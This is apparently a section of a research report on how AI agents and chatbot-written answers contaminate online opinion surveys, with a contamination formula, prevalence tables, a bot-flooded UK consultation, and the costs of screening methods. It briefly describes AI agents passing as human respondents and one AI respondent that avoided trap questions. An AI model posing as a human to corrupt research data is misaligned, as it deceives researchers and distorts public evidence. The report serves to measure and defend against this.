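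Panel companies disagree about whether AI agents are already answering surveys. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026) that the threat still looks mostly hypothetical on the platforms researchers use. Jonathan Robinson of CloudResearch writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that his company has detected fully autonomous agents in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a handful were "genuinely impressive". Both companies sell access to their panels, so they have a reason to reassure customers, and neither can count the agents it fails to detect.

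### How many people ask a chatbot?

Chatbot help is much more common than infiltration. Xu and Malkin tested it themselves in the summer of 2025 and also reviewed earlier estimates.

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Prolific participants who said they had used AI for written answers | 34% |
| MTurk workers who probably used AI to summarise a text | 33–46% |
| Written answers in online surveys since ChatGPT that AI probably wrote | About 30% |
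| Focus group participants who may have used AI | About 21% |
| Participants who copied or pasted text | Up to 45% |
| Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific | Under 10% |
| Xu and Malkin's participants on MTurk | Over 80% |

These rates measure different things. The 34% is the share of people who had *ever* used AI this way, and fewer than 10% of that sample did so very often, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The 45% is an upper limit, since people also copy and paste without using a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes a case that is hard to dispute, in which a participant's answer began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin's own figures come from only about 50 people per group.

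Chatbot help is probably a minor problem for surveys of how much influence people feel they have. Most of the questions ask people to tick a box, which is quicker than consulting a chatbot. People who use a chatbot for written answers most often say they need help expressing their thoughts. The opinion may therefore still be their own, although writing with an AI assistant can also change what people think. Delegating the survey to an AI agent is more worrying because the agent also answers the tick-box questions.

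### How far fake answers move a result

A simple formula shows how much machines change a survey result:

observed share = (1 − *c*) × true share + *c* × machine share

Here *c* is the fraction of answers that come from machines, the true share is the percentage of real people who say yes, and the machine share is the percentage of machines that do. Suppose 31% of people really feel they have a say in government, the same as the OECD's average, but 5% of the answers come from machines that all say yes. The survey will show

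0.95 × 31% + 0.05 × 100% = 34.5%

This is an error of about 3.5 points, while the OECD's average rose by only about one point between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the result for other amounts of contamination.

| Answers from machines | All machines say yes | Half say yes | All say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 31.7% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| **5%** | 34.5% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| **15%** | 41.4% | 33.9% | 26.4% |

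If machines make up a fraction *c* of respondents, the error is *c* × (machine share − true share), so machines that answered exactly as people do would cause no error. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this error if *c* stays the same.

Nobody knows how machines would answer questions about having a say in government, but their answers could be very uniform. When Pew Research Center asked AI models to stand in for real respondents, the models portrayed some opinions as nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Martherus and colleagues found that Operator, when asked for its favourite ice cream, overwhelmingly picked common flavours such as vanilla and chocolate.

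Machines can also create a false trend. If they all answer yes and grow from 1% to 5% of the sample between two waves, the share of respondents who seem to feel they have a say rises from 31.7% to 34.5%, although no real person has changed their mind. But a few per cent of machines can't explain very large changes. To cause all of Iceland's rise in trust in government from 36% to 59%, machines would have had to make up about 36% of the 2025 sample and all report trust.

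A British public consultation shows what happens when *c* is very large. In 2023 the government asked for views on a plan to restrict disposable vapes, and the health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as coming from bots, according to University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of them opposed the restrictions. With the bots included, 81.3% of responses were against restrictions. Without them, 79.6% were in favour, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports. If the remaining 20.4% were against, the formula gives

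0.235 × 20.4% + 0.765 × 100% ≈ 81.3%

The researchers couldn't check the department's classification, and they don't say whether the bots used AI. The department ignored the bots and the ban went ahead. Anyone can respond to a consultation as often as they like, so consultations are far easier to flood than surveys. Consultations also let people exercise actual influence, and officials who expect fakes may take less notice of genuine responses.

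### Which surveys are exposed

Infiltration mainly threatens surveys that people can join by themselves. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) calls polls that recruit offline by random sampling "generally immune" to fake respondents. Pew Research Center explains in an appendix to that report that a fraudster can't volunteer for a random sample, but someone who joins an opt-in panel can take as many surveys as they like and collect a reward for each.

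| Survey | How people take part | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **OECD trust survey** | Mostly online quota samples | Infiltration and delegation |
| **Pew's American Trends Panel** | Random addresses, then mainly online | Delegation |
| **ANES** | Random sample, online or face to face | Delegation in the online part |
| **AIM-WORK** | Random mobile numbers, by telephone | Very little |
| **European Working Conditions Survey, 2024** | Face to face | Very little |

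The OECD's survey is therefore the most exposed of these, although the platform studies didn't test it and its results show no sign of machine answers. Random selection doesn't prevent delegation, since a researcher could just as easily have invited the Miami manager after drawing his address at random. But each person in a random sample can delegate only one set of answers.

Comparisons between groups are riskier than overall averages. Fake respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from these groups and the claim gets them into more surveys. In Mercer's opt-in survey of 11,114 people, 7% answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, which almost no honest person would do. The figure was 10% among those who said they were under 30 and 13% among those who said they were Hispanic. An opt-in survey could find a difference in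 felt control between young and old that comes partly from people lying about their age.

### What the remedies cost

Mercer tested three ways of removing fake respondents from that survey. Trap questions ask about things that almost certainly never happened, such as a visit to the International Space Station. Automated prescreening tests people before the survey starts. Voter-file matching keeps only people whose name and address appear in a commercial database of voters.

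| Method | Respondents removed | Yes to ten or more questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 7% |
| **Trap questions** | 18% | 1% |
| **Automated prescreening** | 48% | 2% |
| **Voter-file matching** | 64% | 12% |

Voter-file matching made the sample worse because it mostly removed honest people. About half of the respondents refused to give their name and address. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Removing the people who refused is a serious problem for surveys of trust and felt influence, because they may be less trusting than the rest.

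Trap questions did well in Mercer's survey. But Mercer ran it in November 2024, when only about 1% of the written answers were probably written by AI, and most of the fake respondents were presumably people. Westwood's AI respondent never claimed to have done anything impossible, so trap questions may not work against machines like it.

Harder tests would also remove real people, and Westwood warns that these could include people with less education or a weaker grasp of the language. Such people tend to have less confidence in their own political ability, so a survey without them would overstate the public's internal efficacy. Identity checks raise privacy concerns and still can't show who filled in the answers. Software that locks the screen during a survey is impractical on phones, which many respondents use.

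Cheaper measures have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that any of them used it, but fewer than 10% had used it without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality fell. *Who Answered This Survey?* suggests asking shorter questions or letting people speak their answers, which might give them less reason to use AI.

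Researchers can also pay for better panels. According to Bradley, a good-quality respondent costs $8.26 on panels that recruit and manage their own members, such as Prolific, compared with $74.43 on marketplaces, where researchers discard so many answers. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first survey and inviting back only those who gave high-quality answers. That suits many experiments, but people who answer carefully may not be typical of the public.

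Random samples and in-person interviews protect best against machine answers, but they cost the most, and fewer people now agree to take part. As a compromise, researchers could keep the large online survey and ask a small random sample the same questions in person. People may answer an interviewer differently, so the two results could differ even without machines. But if the online figure rose by three points between waves and the in-person figure didn't change, researchers would have good reason to check for machines before reporting that people felt more influential.
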